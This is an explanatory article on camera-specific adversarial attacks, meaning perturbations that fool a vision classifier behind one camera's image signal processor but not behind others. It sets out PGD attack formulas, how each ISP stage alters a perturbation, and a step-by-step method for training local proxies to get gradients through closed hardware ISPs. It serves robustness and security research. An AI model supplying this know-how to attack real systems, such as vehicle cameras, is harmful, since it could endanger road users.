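# Camera-specific adversarial attacks that exploit differences between image signal processing pipelines

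## How a camera produces an image and how a perturbation fools a vision model

A camera-specific adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a scene or an image that makes a computer vision model err with images from one kind of camera but leaves its output unchanged with images from others. Such attacks are possible because the model doesn't receive the sensor's raw readings. An image signal processor (ISP), a chip or software in the camera, first turns those readings into a finished colour picture, and different cameras do this differently. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) presented the first method for computing such attacks. One of its illustrations shows a picture of a black swan going through two camera pipelines (a pipeline is everything between the scene and the model: lens, sensor and ISP) to the same classifier, a model that assigns one label to each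 image. The classifier's output is "plane" for the first camera and still "black swan" for the second.

Research on camera-specific attacks combines photographic engineering with the study of inputs built to make models fail, two fields that have had little to do with each other. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, reviewed 42 security papers and placed only five in the part of the pipeline where the image signal processor (ISP) works.

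### From light to a RAW image

Light enters through the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of photodiodes that convert photons into electrical charge. Each photodiode usually corresponds to one pixel. A photodiode measures how much light arrives but not its colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. It repeats a two-by-two block of pixels with one red filter, one blue and two green. Car cameras often replace some of the coloured pixels with "clear" ones, which are not limited to one colour.

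An analogue-to-digital converter then turns each pixel's charge into a number. The resulting grid, with one colour value per pixel, is the RAW image. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, write the value at position (x, y) as

RAW(x, y) = b + n_q + κ · min(e_s, n_d + n_I + Σ e(x, y, λ))

The sum counts the electrons that light of all wavelengths λ frees at that pixel. The terms n_d and n_I are stray electrons unrelated to the scene, and n_I varies with the sensor's temperature. A pixel can hold at most e_s electrons, and any light beyond that is not recorded. The gain κ amplifies the result, n_q is the converter's rounding error, and b is the black level, the small positive number that a sensor outputs in complete darkness. Most of these quantities vary from camera to camera, as do the lens and the exact colours that the filters let through. Two cameras pointed at the same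 scene therefore produce different data even before an ISP processes it.

Sensors also differ in how precisely they record brightness. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) reports that a typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness (10 bits), and larger cameras distinguish 4,096 to 16,384. Phan and colleagues used a sensor that delivers 1920 by 1200 pixels at 12 bits and rescaled its output to 16 bits, so each RAW value lies between 0 and 65,535. Many sensors also alter RAW data before it leaves the chip, by correcting defective pixels, removing some noise or even adjusting tones.

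### What the ISP does with it

Each pixel of a RAW image has only one of the three colour values, recorded in a colour space specific to that sensor. Before the main processing stages, the ISP subtracts the black level, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light.

- White balance scales the red, green and blue readings so that a white object looks white under sunlight and lamplight alike.
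- Denoising removes the random variation that comes from the electronics and from the grainy nature of light itself.
- Demosaicing supplies the two missing colours at each pixel from the pixels around it.
- Colour correction converts the sensor's own colours into a standard colour space, often with a shift towards a look that the manufacturer prefers.
- Tone mapping compresses the sensor's range of brightness into the 256 to 1,024 levels of an ordinary picture, usually adding contrast on the way.
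- Sharpening amplifies edges and fine detail that the lens and the demosaicing have softened.
- Scaling changes the picture's dimensions to suit a screen, a zoom setting or a vision model.
- Compression, usually to the JPEG format, discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

Demosaicing estimates the colour values that the sensor did not record at each pixel. In the simplest version, the green value at a red pixel is the average of the four green pixels next to it. Commercial versions weight the neighbours by their similarity to avoid blurring across edges, so the calculation depends on what the picture contains.

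The order above is only a convention. Phan and colleagues describe white balance as the usual first step, before demosaicing. Delbracio and colleagues put it immediately after demosaicing and put noise reduction late, though they note that some ISPs reduce noise earlier, or twice. In *FreqAdapt* (2026) and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), two papers on image processing for vision models, white balance comes after both demosaicing and denoising.

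### Why ISPs differ

Many of the algorithms are trade secrets of the ISP's manufacturer. Two camera makers who buy the same ISP can also configure it differently to achieve their own photographic styles. Delbracio and colleagues describe "golden eye" experts who tune the colour tables to give pictures the look that customers associate with the brand. Some makers sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions, making pictures slightly more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

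This tuning has mostly served human viewers. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes the stages of an ISP as a way to make images pleasant to look at, which may not be what a pedestrian detector needs. In a car, one camera may feed both a detector and a screen. The chip designer Arm says in *Picture Perfect*, the launch announcement for its Mali-C71 processor, that the two tasks have "contrasting requirements", so the chip produces two differently processed outputs from one stream of readings. The chip's successor, the Mali-C71AE, manages the range of brightness separately for display and computer vision, according to Arm's *Image Signal Processing for Automotive and Industrial Applications*. Knowing which ISP a camera uses is therefore not enough to know which image the model receives.

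Settings also change from shot to shot. The camera raises its gain in dim light, and the strength of denoising often increases with the gain. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the illumination from the picture. Many phones also merge a burst of frames into one picture; HDR+, the method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, combines two to eight. A camera may therefore process images somewhat differently at dusk than it did when an attacker studied it at noon.

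Two processors recur in the experiments on camera-specific attacks, the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. Phan and colleagues give the order of stages in each:

| | ARM Mali-C71 | Movidius Myriad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before demosaicing | Fusion of several exposures; processing of the extended brightness range; noise reduction; corner brightening and tone mapping | White balance; denoising; corner brightening; a further filter on the RAW data |
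| After demosaicing | Second tone mapping; colour correction | Brightness channel: local tone mapping, denoising, sharpening. Colour channels: median filter, denoising. Then recombination and global tone mapping |

The Mali-C71 finishes noise reduction before demosaicing and maps tones both before and after it. The Myriad 2 reduces noise before and after demosaicing but maps tones only afterwards, with brightness and colour processed separately. The Mali-C71 diagram has no block for sharpening or white balance. This probably reflects the diagram's lack of detail as much as the chip's design, because Arm supplies software that controls automatic white balance.

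The right-hand column shows the sequence of operations that Phan and colleagues assembled on the Myriad 2, but the chip doesn't fix that sequence, and other developers assemble their own. Phan and colleagues call both processors automotive, though the label fits the Mali-C71, which Arm designed for driver assistance, better than the Myriad 2. Eyes of Things' *Myriad2 VPU*, a page that reproduces Movidius's product text, lists phones, wearables, home automation, industrial devices and robots as uses for the chip, but does not mention cars.

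### How a perturbation fools a model

An adversarial example is an input whose classification an attacker can change to a class of the attacker's choice, often by altering the input so slightly that a person still recognises the original. This deliberate alteration is called a perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples this way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering an effective way to compute such inputs in 2013.

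In symbols, a classifier f turns an image x into a list of probabilities, one for each label, and its output is the label with the highest. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which holds one number for every pixel value, and wants x + δ to come out as the target class t. The perturbation bound ε (epsilon) is the most by which any single pixel value may change:

|δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

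For finished images, whose values run from 0 to 255, a common bound on the perturbation is 8/255 of the full range, or eight steps. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that models pairing a language model with a standard image encoder were severely vulnerable at that bound. For RAW images, Phan and colleagues allowed a change of 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, which is about 3% of the range and nearly the same fraction as 8/255.

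To find a suitable δ, the attacker needs a measure of how far the model is from the wrong answer. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log(p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the target class. If the model gives "plane" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the signs of these entries:

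δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), t)) )

The attacker starts from a random δ within the bound and computes the gradient. The attacker then lowers each pixel value whose gradient entry is positive by a small step α, and raises those with negative entries by the same amount. The projection Π brings any entry of δ beyond ε back to the limit, and the attacker also clips the image to its valid range before computing the gradient again and repeating the process. Phan and colleagues ran 30 rounds with a step of 50 on RAW images, so a value could move by at most 1,500 from its random start. An attacker who wants any error, rather than a particular one, increases the loss of the correct label instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule in that form and calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

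A single step changes each pixel only slightly, but it changes all of them at once. To a first approximation, it lowers the loss by α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of Phan and colleagues' classifier, the gradient has 150,528 entries. Ordinary noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its random changes raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, so they mostly cancel.

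When the input comes from a camera, the function f has two parts. The ISP, h, turns the RAW image x into a picture, and the classifier, g, labels the picture, so f(x) = g(h(x)). The gradient with respect to the RAW image depends on both. Attackers can't compute gradients through a hardware ISP, so they train a proxy, a neural network that imitates the ISP, and differentiate the proxy instead.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. In NIST's terms, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture, while a black-box attack assumes little or none. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Phan and colleagues worked between these two settings,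 since they had full knowledge of the classifier but could only feed images to the hardware ISPs and record the outputs.

In a physical attack, an object, print, screen or light in the scene carries the perturbation, while a file-based attack alters the image file. This distinction doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. NIST's examples of physical attacks include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that keep a classifier from recognizing a road sign.

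A "targeted" attack normally means one with a chosen target class. Phan and colleagues also use the term "targeted camera attack", where the target is a camera. "Camera-specific attack" is a clearer name for this.

### Where a perturbation can enter

An attacker can change the scene without access to the device, as long as the change is in the camera's field of view. The perturbation must still work after it has been manufactured, captured through the lens and sensor, and processed by every stage of the ISP. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports experiments with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera in which printed patterns differed markedly from their digital originals, even though they came from an industrial printer worth about $35,000. Kühr and colleagues rate scene attacks from low to high risk. The riskiest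 need no knowledge of the victim's system and work from ten metres or more, while many of the others require white-box knowledge or special equipment.

A perturbation added to the RAW data passes through the ISP but not the lens or sensor. To add it, the attacker must get between the sensor and the processor. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a paper on proving that images are authentic, points out that the usual connection carries RAW data without encryption or authentication, and that shops openly sell adapters that feed any video into it. Kühr and colleagues nevertheless give an attack on this connection their lowest risk rating, because it requires several experts, custom equipment and access from less than ten centimetres away.

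The two judgements are compatible because they depend on whose device it is. A forger can open up their own phone, but someone attacking another person's car has to reach the wiring first. An attacker who can replace the whole video feed also has little need for a subtle perturbation. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes interference from outside the device, in which a 3-watt signal sent into a small sensor's cable from an antenna five centimetres away disturbed its images. Setting each pixel to a chosen value would require far finer control.

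A change to the finished file does not pass through an ISP, so it reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it unless software resizes or recompresses the picture. Anyone who uploads a photograph to an online service controls the file completely, but in a self-driving car the finished image exists only briefly inside the vehicle's computers, which an attacker would first have to break into. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes control over the model's input as difficult to achieve in the real world, though physical attacks build on methods developed for digital attacks.

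Kühr and colleagues rate the camera-specific attack on ISPs a medium risk. They list the scene as its entry point and say it requires no inside knowledge, which makes the attack look easier than it was in Phan and colleagues' ISP experiments. Phan and colleagues photographed a screen and then digitally added a perturbation to the RAW image, and they used the classifier's internals to compute that perturbation.

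### The assumption that the camera does not matter

Most earlier physical attacks assumed that the camera leaves the pattern unaltered, which Zhang and colleagues also describe as the typical assumption. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, for instance, printed adversarial images and photographed them without modelling how the camera would change them. Athalye and colleagues went further and optimised their patterns to withstand many random alterations of the image, which gives some general tolerance but does not model any particular ISP.

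Phan and colleagues tested the assumption directly, with a simple three-element lens and the Mali-C71. They showed images on a monitor, with perturbations limited to 0.08 of the brightness range. When they computed the perturbation as if the camera changed nothing, 0.1% of the attacks succeeded. When they included the camera in the computation, with the same bound and algorithm, success rose to as much as 95%. The comparison covers the whole path from screen to finished picture, so the effects of the ISP, the lens and the monitor can't be separated. It also covers only one pairing of lens and ISP.

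Some later work has dropped the assumption. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) names two attacks that build a simulated ISP into the optimisation. ProjAttacker projects light onto objects, and Camera-Agnostic Patch uses a printed pattern intended to work with any camera.

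## What each processing stage does to a perturbation, and why cameras disagree

An ISP processes a perturbation together with the image that carries it. Phan and colleagues ran the same perturbed RAW image through four ISPs, then subtracted each ISP's output for the unperturbed image from its output for the perturbed one. The four resulting patterns had a similar coarse structure but differed in detail, and only the pattern from the intended ISP fooled the classifier. Phan and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats the other three as noise.

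### One classifier, several sensitive directions

In the system f(x) = g(h(x)), with the ISP h and the classifier g, a small change δ in the RAW image changes the finished picture by about J·δ. Here J is the Jacobian of h, a table with one row for each output value and one column for each RAW value. Each entry states how fast that output value rises when that RAW value goes up slightly. The classifier then responds to the changed picture according to its own gradient, and the chain rule combines the two:

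∇f(x) = Jᵀ · ∇g(h(x))

Multiplying the classifier's gradient at the finished picture by the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ gives the gradient at the RAW image. This gradient points in the system's sensitive direction, where a small RAW change of a given length has the greatest effect. Two cameras with the same classifier g but different ISPs generally have different sensitive directions.

As an illustration, take an image of two pixels and a classifier whose score for the wrong label is three times the first pixel plus the second, so its weights are (3, 1). ISP A passes both pixels through unchanged, and its sensitive direction is (3, 1). ISP B replaces both pixels with their average. Every entry of its Jacobian is 0.5, which gives a sensitive direction of (2, 2). The table shows what four perturbations, all of length 1, do to the score:

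| Perturbation | Rise in score behind A | Rise in score behind B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1)/√10, the strongest for A | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| (1, 1)/√2, the strongest for B | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (−1, 3)/√10 | 0 | 1.26 |

The perturbations in the last two rows are camera-specific, and each fails on the other camera for a different reason. The perturbation (1, −1)/√2 leaves the average of the two pixels unchanged, so the classifier behind B receives the same picture as it would without the perturbation. The perturbation (−1, 3)/√10 passes through A intact, but its effects on the score through the two pixels cancel. This kind of cancellation must also occur in Phan and colleagues' pictures, because the perturbation remains visible behind all four ISPs.

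### How far apart the directions must be

The two sensitive directions, a and b, meet at an angle θ. To raise the score behind A without changing the score behind B, an attacker needs a perturbation perpendicular to b. If a and b are parallel, no such perturbation affects A's score. Otherwise the best perturbation points along the part of a that is perpendicular to b, and at length r it raises A's score by r · ‖a‖ · sin θ. In the two-pixel example, θ is 26.6 degrees and its sine is 0.447, so keeping B's score fixed reduces the largest possible effect on A by slightly more than half. A limit on each pixel of the perturbation, such as ε, changes the formula, but the directions must still differ.

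The cosine of the same angle also determines how well ordinary attacks transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) showed this for transfer between models. To a first approximation, an attack computed on a substitute model has cos θ times the effect of one computed on the target itself. In the example, the cosine is 0.89, and A's strongest perturbation raises B's score by 2.53 out of a possible 2.83. Two cameras can therefore share most single-camera attacks and still be vulnerable to camera-specific ones, so a high transfer rate between them is no evidence against camera-specific attacks.

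In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) tested a similar situation. They added noise-removing networks to a small classifier of handwritten digits, one in front of the classifier, where an ISP would be, and one after each of two inner layers. They computed attacks with all three networks in place, then removed one or two. As long as the front network stayed, the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.77 with the original gradients, and the strongest type of attack still succeeded on 78% to 96% of images. When it was removed, the cosine similarity fell to 0.19–0.25 and the success rate to 0.3% or less. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.99 or higher, but it was calculated from only six arrangements, which fall into two clusters.

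Real images have far more than two values, so the attacker has more ways to perturb them. Liang and Pun (2026) point out in *Fast Preemptive Robustification* that unrelated directions in a space of 3 × 224 × 224 dimensions have a cosine close to zero; its typical size is about 0.003. The directions for two cameras come from the same classifier and the same scene, so their cosine is presumably much larger. But each score that the attacker wants to hold constant imposes only one linear condition on the perturbation. Phan and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and each of their RAW images has 2,304,000 values to adjust. Holding all 1,000 probabilities constant behind three other cameras takes at most 2,997 conditions, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. If two ISPs are nearly identical, though, the sine is tiny, and the perturbation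 that separates them may have to be too large to go unnoticed.

### Where the linear picture fails

All of this assumes that the gradient stays the same across the whole perturbation. Demontis and colleagues note that this is reasonable for small perturbations, but for larger ones only if the function curves little. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compared tens of pairs of models and found that their gradients tended to grow further apart after the first few steps of an attack. A perturbation that leaves a camera unaffected at the first step may affect it by the thirtieth, so the attacker has to keep recomputing the gradients for every camera.

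ISPs also contain operations with no useful gradient. If a pixel is already at its maximum, raising its RAW value does nothing. Rounding creates the same problem on a small scale. *RawVLA* (2026), a paper on camera processing for robots, notes that rounding merges nearby values and may remove weak edges and texture. Suppose an ISP applies the brightness curve discussed below and rounds to 256 levels. One of Phan and colleagues' attack steps, 50 on the 16-bit scale, then shifts a mid-grey pixel by about an eighth of an output level, so the rounded value usually doesn't change until several steps have added up.

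### Demosaicing and denoising

Some processing stages disrupt perturbations much more than others. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied simple transformations one at a time to 1,000 attacked images and counted how many the classifier then labelled correctly. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks for two of their three attack methods and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of attacks computed in many small steps. The most fragile perturbations came from the method that works step by step towards a chosen target class. Camera-specific attacks are computed in much the same way, which is probably another reason they are sensitive to the camera.

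Demosaicing spreads each RAW value over the surrounding pixels. In the simple version that Phan and colleagues used in their software ISPs, raising one red RAW value by 8 raises the red channel by 8 at that pixel, by 4 at the four nearest pixels and by 2 at the four diagonal ones. If the attacker alternates the sign from each red RAW pixel to the next, the contributions cancel at every pixel in between. An ISP that weights neighbours by their similarity produces a different pattern from the same RAW data. According to Zhao and colleagues, random sensor noise arises separately at each pixel but leaves the ISP as a texture that links neighbouring pixels and colour channels and has features specific to the camera model.

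Denoising removes fine, weak patterns, and many perturbations are exactly that. The bilateral filter, a common method, replaces each pixel I(p) with a weighted average of its neighbours I(q):

I′(p) = (1/W) · Σ G_s(‖p − q‖) · G_r(|I(p) − I(q)|) · I(q)

G_s and G_r are bell-shaped curves that give less weight to neighbours that are far away or very different in value, and W makes the weights add up to 1. Phan and colleagues set the width of G_r to 0.138. In a grey picture on a scale from 0 to 1, a neighbour that differs by 0.03, the size of their perturbation bound, keeps 98% of its weight, while a neighbour across an edge of 0.5 keeps about 0.1%. The filter therefore averages the perturbation away but preserves the outlines of objects.

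*Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2018) found that a bilateral filter with hand-chosen settings restored the original label for 94% to 99% of attacked images, though the attacks did not account for the filter. When a small network chose the settings instead, one classifier's accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 0.2% to 71.6%, while its accuracy on unattacked images fell from 78.8% to 71.7%.

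Phan and colleagues' two software ISPs differ only in that one includes a bilateral filter, so comparing them isolates this stage. When they computed attacks through the filter, the classifier behind the unfiltered ISP also mislabelled 94.3% of the images. When they computed attacks without the filter, the classifier behind the filtered ISP mislabelled only 40.4%. An attack computed through the filter has to rely on patterns that survive it, which also work without the filter, while an attack computed without it can use fine patterns that the filter then removes. Demontis and colleagues' analysis offers an explanation for the asymmetry. The effect of a transferred attack depends not only on the angle between the two gradients, which is the same in both directions, but also on the size of the target's own gradient, and filtering makes a system less sensitive to fine detail.

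### White balance and colour correction

If white balance multiplies the red readings by a gain of 2, it also doubles any perturbation of the red pixels. Gains are positive, so they change the size of the gradient's entries but not their signs, and PGD uses only the signs. A single PGD step would therefore be identical for two cameras that differ only in white balance, as long as the classifier's gradient stayed the same. The sensitive directions still differ when the ratios between the gains differ, so a camera-specific perturbation is still possible, but white balance removes no detail. This fits the small effect that Kurakin and colleagues measured for brightness and contrast.

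Colour correction mixes the channels using a three-by-three matrix, which differs between cameras because their colour filters differ, as *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* (2023) explains. The entries can be negative. If the row for red is a hypothetical (1.6, −0.4, −0.2), raising the green reading by 10 lowers the red output by 4. With a different camera's matrix, the same change could leave red unchanged.

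### Tone mapping

A tone curve amplifies a perturbation in some parts of the picture and shrinks it in others. A simple model of the usual curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. This gives dark tones a larger share of the output levels, because people notice small differences in them more easily. Phan and colleagues' perturbation bound is 3.05% of full scale. That amount raises the output by about 52 of 255 levels when added to a black pixel, but by only about 5 when added to a pixel at half scale.

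The pure power curve is infinitely steep at black, which no real camera reproduces. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) sets out the standard curve for computer images, which starts with a straight segment of slope 12.92. With that curve the two results are about 49 and 5 levels, so replacing the pure power curve matters only for much smaller changes. The S-shaped curve that some cameras add makes a bigger difference. It reserves more levels for the middle of the range, according to *Controllable Image Enhancement* (2022), so it strengthens a perturbation on a mid-grey road surface and weakens one in the shadow under a car. An attacker who targets one of two cameras with different curves can place the perturbation where only that camera's curve is steep.

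However, dark areas are not always the best place for a perturbation. *RawVLA* points out that brightening after capture amplifies the sensor's noise together with the signal, so it does not make a physical attack any clearer. The curve also acts only on what earlier stages leave of the perturbation. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the tone curve alone would have made the perturbation strongest in the black areas at the top left of the picture, but the Mali-C71, unlike the other ISPs, suppressed it there.

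### Sharpening

Sharpening counteracts denoising by amplifying differences between neighbouring pixels. Liang and Pun write a common version as x + α · (K ∗ x), where K ∗ x, the Laplacian response, measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbours, and α sets the strength. If K has 8 at its centre and −1 at the eight surrounding positions, and α is 0.1, a single pixel that the attacker has raised by 10 levels ends up 18 levels higher, and each neighbour drops by 1. If the attacker raises a whole area evenly, sharpening leaves that increase unchanged inside the area.

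Their experiments also show that sharpening can weaken an attack. They averaged perturbations computed on ten classifiers and found that the average pointed partly against the image's own Laplacian response, with a cosine of about −0.2. Sharpening a picture before the attack moves it in the opposite direction from that average, and it reduced the success rate of transferred attacks with a chosen target class from 10.7% to 4.1%. This result applies to perturbations added to a finished file. A perturbation in the scene or the RAW data arrives before the sharpening stage, which strengthens the picture's edges and the perturbation together. Whether the stronger perturbation outweighs the protection from stronger edges probably depends on the camera and the pattern.

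### Compression

JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each, most coarsely for the finest waves. This rounding erases a perturbation too weak to push a wave's strength to the next rounding level and enlarges one that is just strong enough.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran the earliest dedicated test in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, using JPEG quality 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. A perturbation of 1/255 cut the average probability of the original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression hardly helped. They also randomly shuffled JPEG's changes to each image among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. The probability did not recover, so JPEG must do something more specific than add noise.

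Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, got much stronger protection, at quality 25 and with a bound of 8/255:

| Classifier | Accuracy without JPEG | With JPEG that the attacker ignored | With JPEG that the attacker modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 98% | 21% |
| Vision transformer | 1% | 56% | 4% |

The difference from the 2016 result is probably because Räber and colleagues compressed more heavily, used an easier set of ten classes, and attacked in many small steps, which produces the fine perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues found fragile. The last column matters most for camera-specific attacks. Compression that the attacker has modelled offers little protection, but an attack can still affect a camera that compresses heavily differently from one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' defence converts pictures back to RAW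 data and processes them again to suppress the perturbation.

The JPEG quality setting can determine whether an attack succeeds. *DRIFT* (2026), an attack that places a patterned patch in view of robot-control models, succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two of four sets of tasks when the quality was 75 or higher. At about 50–60 and below, its success fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the four. Including compression when computing the patch raised success at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%.

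Compression weakens only perturbations already in the image. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compressed small images before attacking them. One classifier's accuracy fell to 8.5%, compared with 23.4% under the same type of attack on uncompressed images. They argue that compression moves images closer to the boundary between labels. Compression may also have lowered accuracy by itself, so the gap probably overstates what the attacker gained.

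### Why the order of stages matters

The Jacobian of a whole ISP is the product of its stages' Jacobians, and this product generally changes with the order of the stages. Take the bilateral filter and the power curve again, with a perturbation of 3.05% on one pixel in a black area. If the filter comes first, the pixel differs from its neighbours by 0.03, they keep 98% of their weight, and the filter averages most of the perturbation away. If the curve comes first, it raises the difference to 0.2, so the neighbours keep only a third of their weight in the filter and much more of the perturbation survives. Two cameras with the same stages and settings, but in a different order, would therefore output different values for this pixel. In practice the settings differ too, because, as *Adversarial RAW* (2022) notes, each stage needs repeated tuning for particular cameras and scenes.

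This could be why the Mali-C71, which denoises before tone mapping, suppressed the perturbation in dark areas. But the Myriad 2 also does some of its denoising before tone mapping, and neither chip's filters are publicly documented in enough detail to tell whether this is the cause.

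## Computing gradients through a closed hardware processor

To attack a RAW image with PGD, an attacker needs the classifier's gradient ∇g and the ISP's Jacobian J, which are combined by the chain rule. Phan and colleagues could calculate ∇g exactly, but the Mali-C71 and the Myriad 2 output only images, not derivatives, so the attacker has to estimate J from examples of inputs and outputs.

### Differentiable proxies

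The method comes from camera tuning. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-Box Image Processing Using Differentiable Proxies*, Tseng and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to reproduce an ISP's output under many different settings so that they could find good settings automatically. Every operation in the network has a known derivative, so they could follow its gradient to better settings and then use those settings in the real ISP. Mannan and Heide, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Phan on the attack, which keeps the settings fixed and changes the RAW image instead.

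Phan and colleagues' proxy first applies the same simple demosaicing as their software ISPs, then passes the result to a U-Net. This network halves the picture's resolution three times and then enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Phan and colleagues found that the separate demosaicing step made training more stable and the proxy more accurate, probably because the U-Net then starts from a reasonable colour picture and only has to learn how the ISP's version differs from it.

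They trained the proxy on 4,200 images from ImageNet and kept another 500 for validation. Training minimised the average absolute error between the real ISP's output h(x) and the proxy's output h̃(x):

L = (1 / (N · d)) · Σ ‖h(x_i) − h̃(x_i)‖₁

Here N is the number of images and d is the number of pixels in each. Tseng and colleagues' loss also had a perceptual term, which is lower when images look more alike, but Phan and colleagues left it out.

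### Why a good copy can have a bad gradient

This loss compares finished pictures, but the attack uses the proxy's slope. If an ISP converts 16-bit RAW values to 8-bit output by dividing them by 257, each RAW step raises the output by 0.0039 levels. A proxy whose output wavered around the correct value by at most half a level, with one full wave every 500 RAW steps, would produce pictures that nobody could tell from the real ones. However, its slope would swing between −0.0024 and 0.0102 and would be negative over 29% of the range, where PGD would move the pixel in the wrong direction.

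The proxy is also trained on ordinary photographs, which contain few of the fine, structured patterns that make up a perturbation. The training loss therefore barely constrains how the proxy responds to those patterns.

Camera-specific attacks suffer more from such errors than single-camera attacks. In the earlier two-pixel example, suppose the attacker's estimate of camera B's sensitive direction is off by 10 degrees. A single-camera attack on B still has cos 10°, or 98%, of its full effect. A camera-specific attack on A needs a perturbation exactly perpendicular to B's direction, so the same error changes B's score by 2.83 · sin 10° = 0.49, while the intended rise in A's score is only 1.41. Consistent with this, Phan and colleagues found that attacks using ordinary proxies often failed, even though the proxies produced pictures that looked like the real ISP's, and that camera-specific attacks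 did poorly even with a large perturbation bound.

### The local proxy

Phan and colleagues' solution was to retrain the proxy on the kind of input that the attack will produce. They call the result a local proxy, because it only has to be accurate in the neighbourhood of the chosen images:

1. Start with the ordinary proxy and the set of images to attack.
2. For one of these images, draw a random target class and a random perturbation bound between α and ε + α (50 to 2,050 in the RAW experiments). Compute a PGD attack on the proxy and the classifier together.
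3. Run the perturbed RAW image through the real ISP and store the input and output as a pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times for every image.
5. Continue training the proxy on these pairs and the original images, with the same loss and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rate at which the first training ended.

The perturbed image doesn't have to fool the real system in step 3. If the proxy's gradient is wrong, the attack in step 2 tends to exploit the mistake, and the real ISP's output then corrects it.

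Papernot and colleagues' *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the idea of using a model's own gradients to choose new training inputs. They built a substitute for an entire unknown classifier and used the substitute's Jacobian to find directions in which the output varied, then used those directions to choose their next queries to the original. Phan and colleagues already knew the classifier, so they only had to imitate the ISP.

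In *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why perturbed pairs help. A small perturbation δ changes the ISP's output by about J·δ, where J is the ISP's Jacobian. If a proxy reproduces the real output at both x and x + δ, it also reproduces the change between them, so its Jacobian must be approximately correct in the direction δ. For the local proxy, these directions come from attacks, so they are probably close to those the final attack will use.

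Momeni and colleagues build this into the loss itself, which compares the changes between neighbouring inputs instead of the outputs:

L = average of ‖(ĥ(x′) − ĥ(x)) − (h(x′) − h(x))‖₁

In this formula, ĥ is the proxy and x′ is one of the nearest neighbours of x. A constant error, such as a slight colour cast, cancels out. In a simulated network of oscillators, 200 optimisation steps with this kind of proxy reduced the objective to 0.081, compared with 0.131 for a proxy trained on outputs alone and 0.048 for exact gradients. Phan and colleagues kept the ordinary loss. It is a weaker constraint because errors that are small relative to the picture can still be large relative to the change that δ causes.

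Even so, the local proxy raised the success rate of single-camera attacks by more than 12% (presumably percentage points) on both the Myriad 2 and the Mali-C71, at every perturbation bound tested. In one example, the attack from the ordinary proxy failed on the real ISP, while the attack from the local proxy produced the target class, "Shetland". The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the perturbations, because the local proxy, unlike the ordinary one, also trains on the images under attack.

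Phan and colleagues also compared the classifier's confidence on images processed by the local proxy with its confidence on images processed by the real ISP. The two differed by less than 0.1 for up to 90% of images, which is close enough for most single-camera attacks. But a camera-specific attack counts toward their strict success rate only if the other cameras' confidence changes by less than 0.15, and an error of 0.1 uses up two-thirds of that margin.

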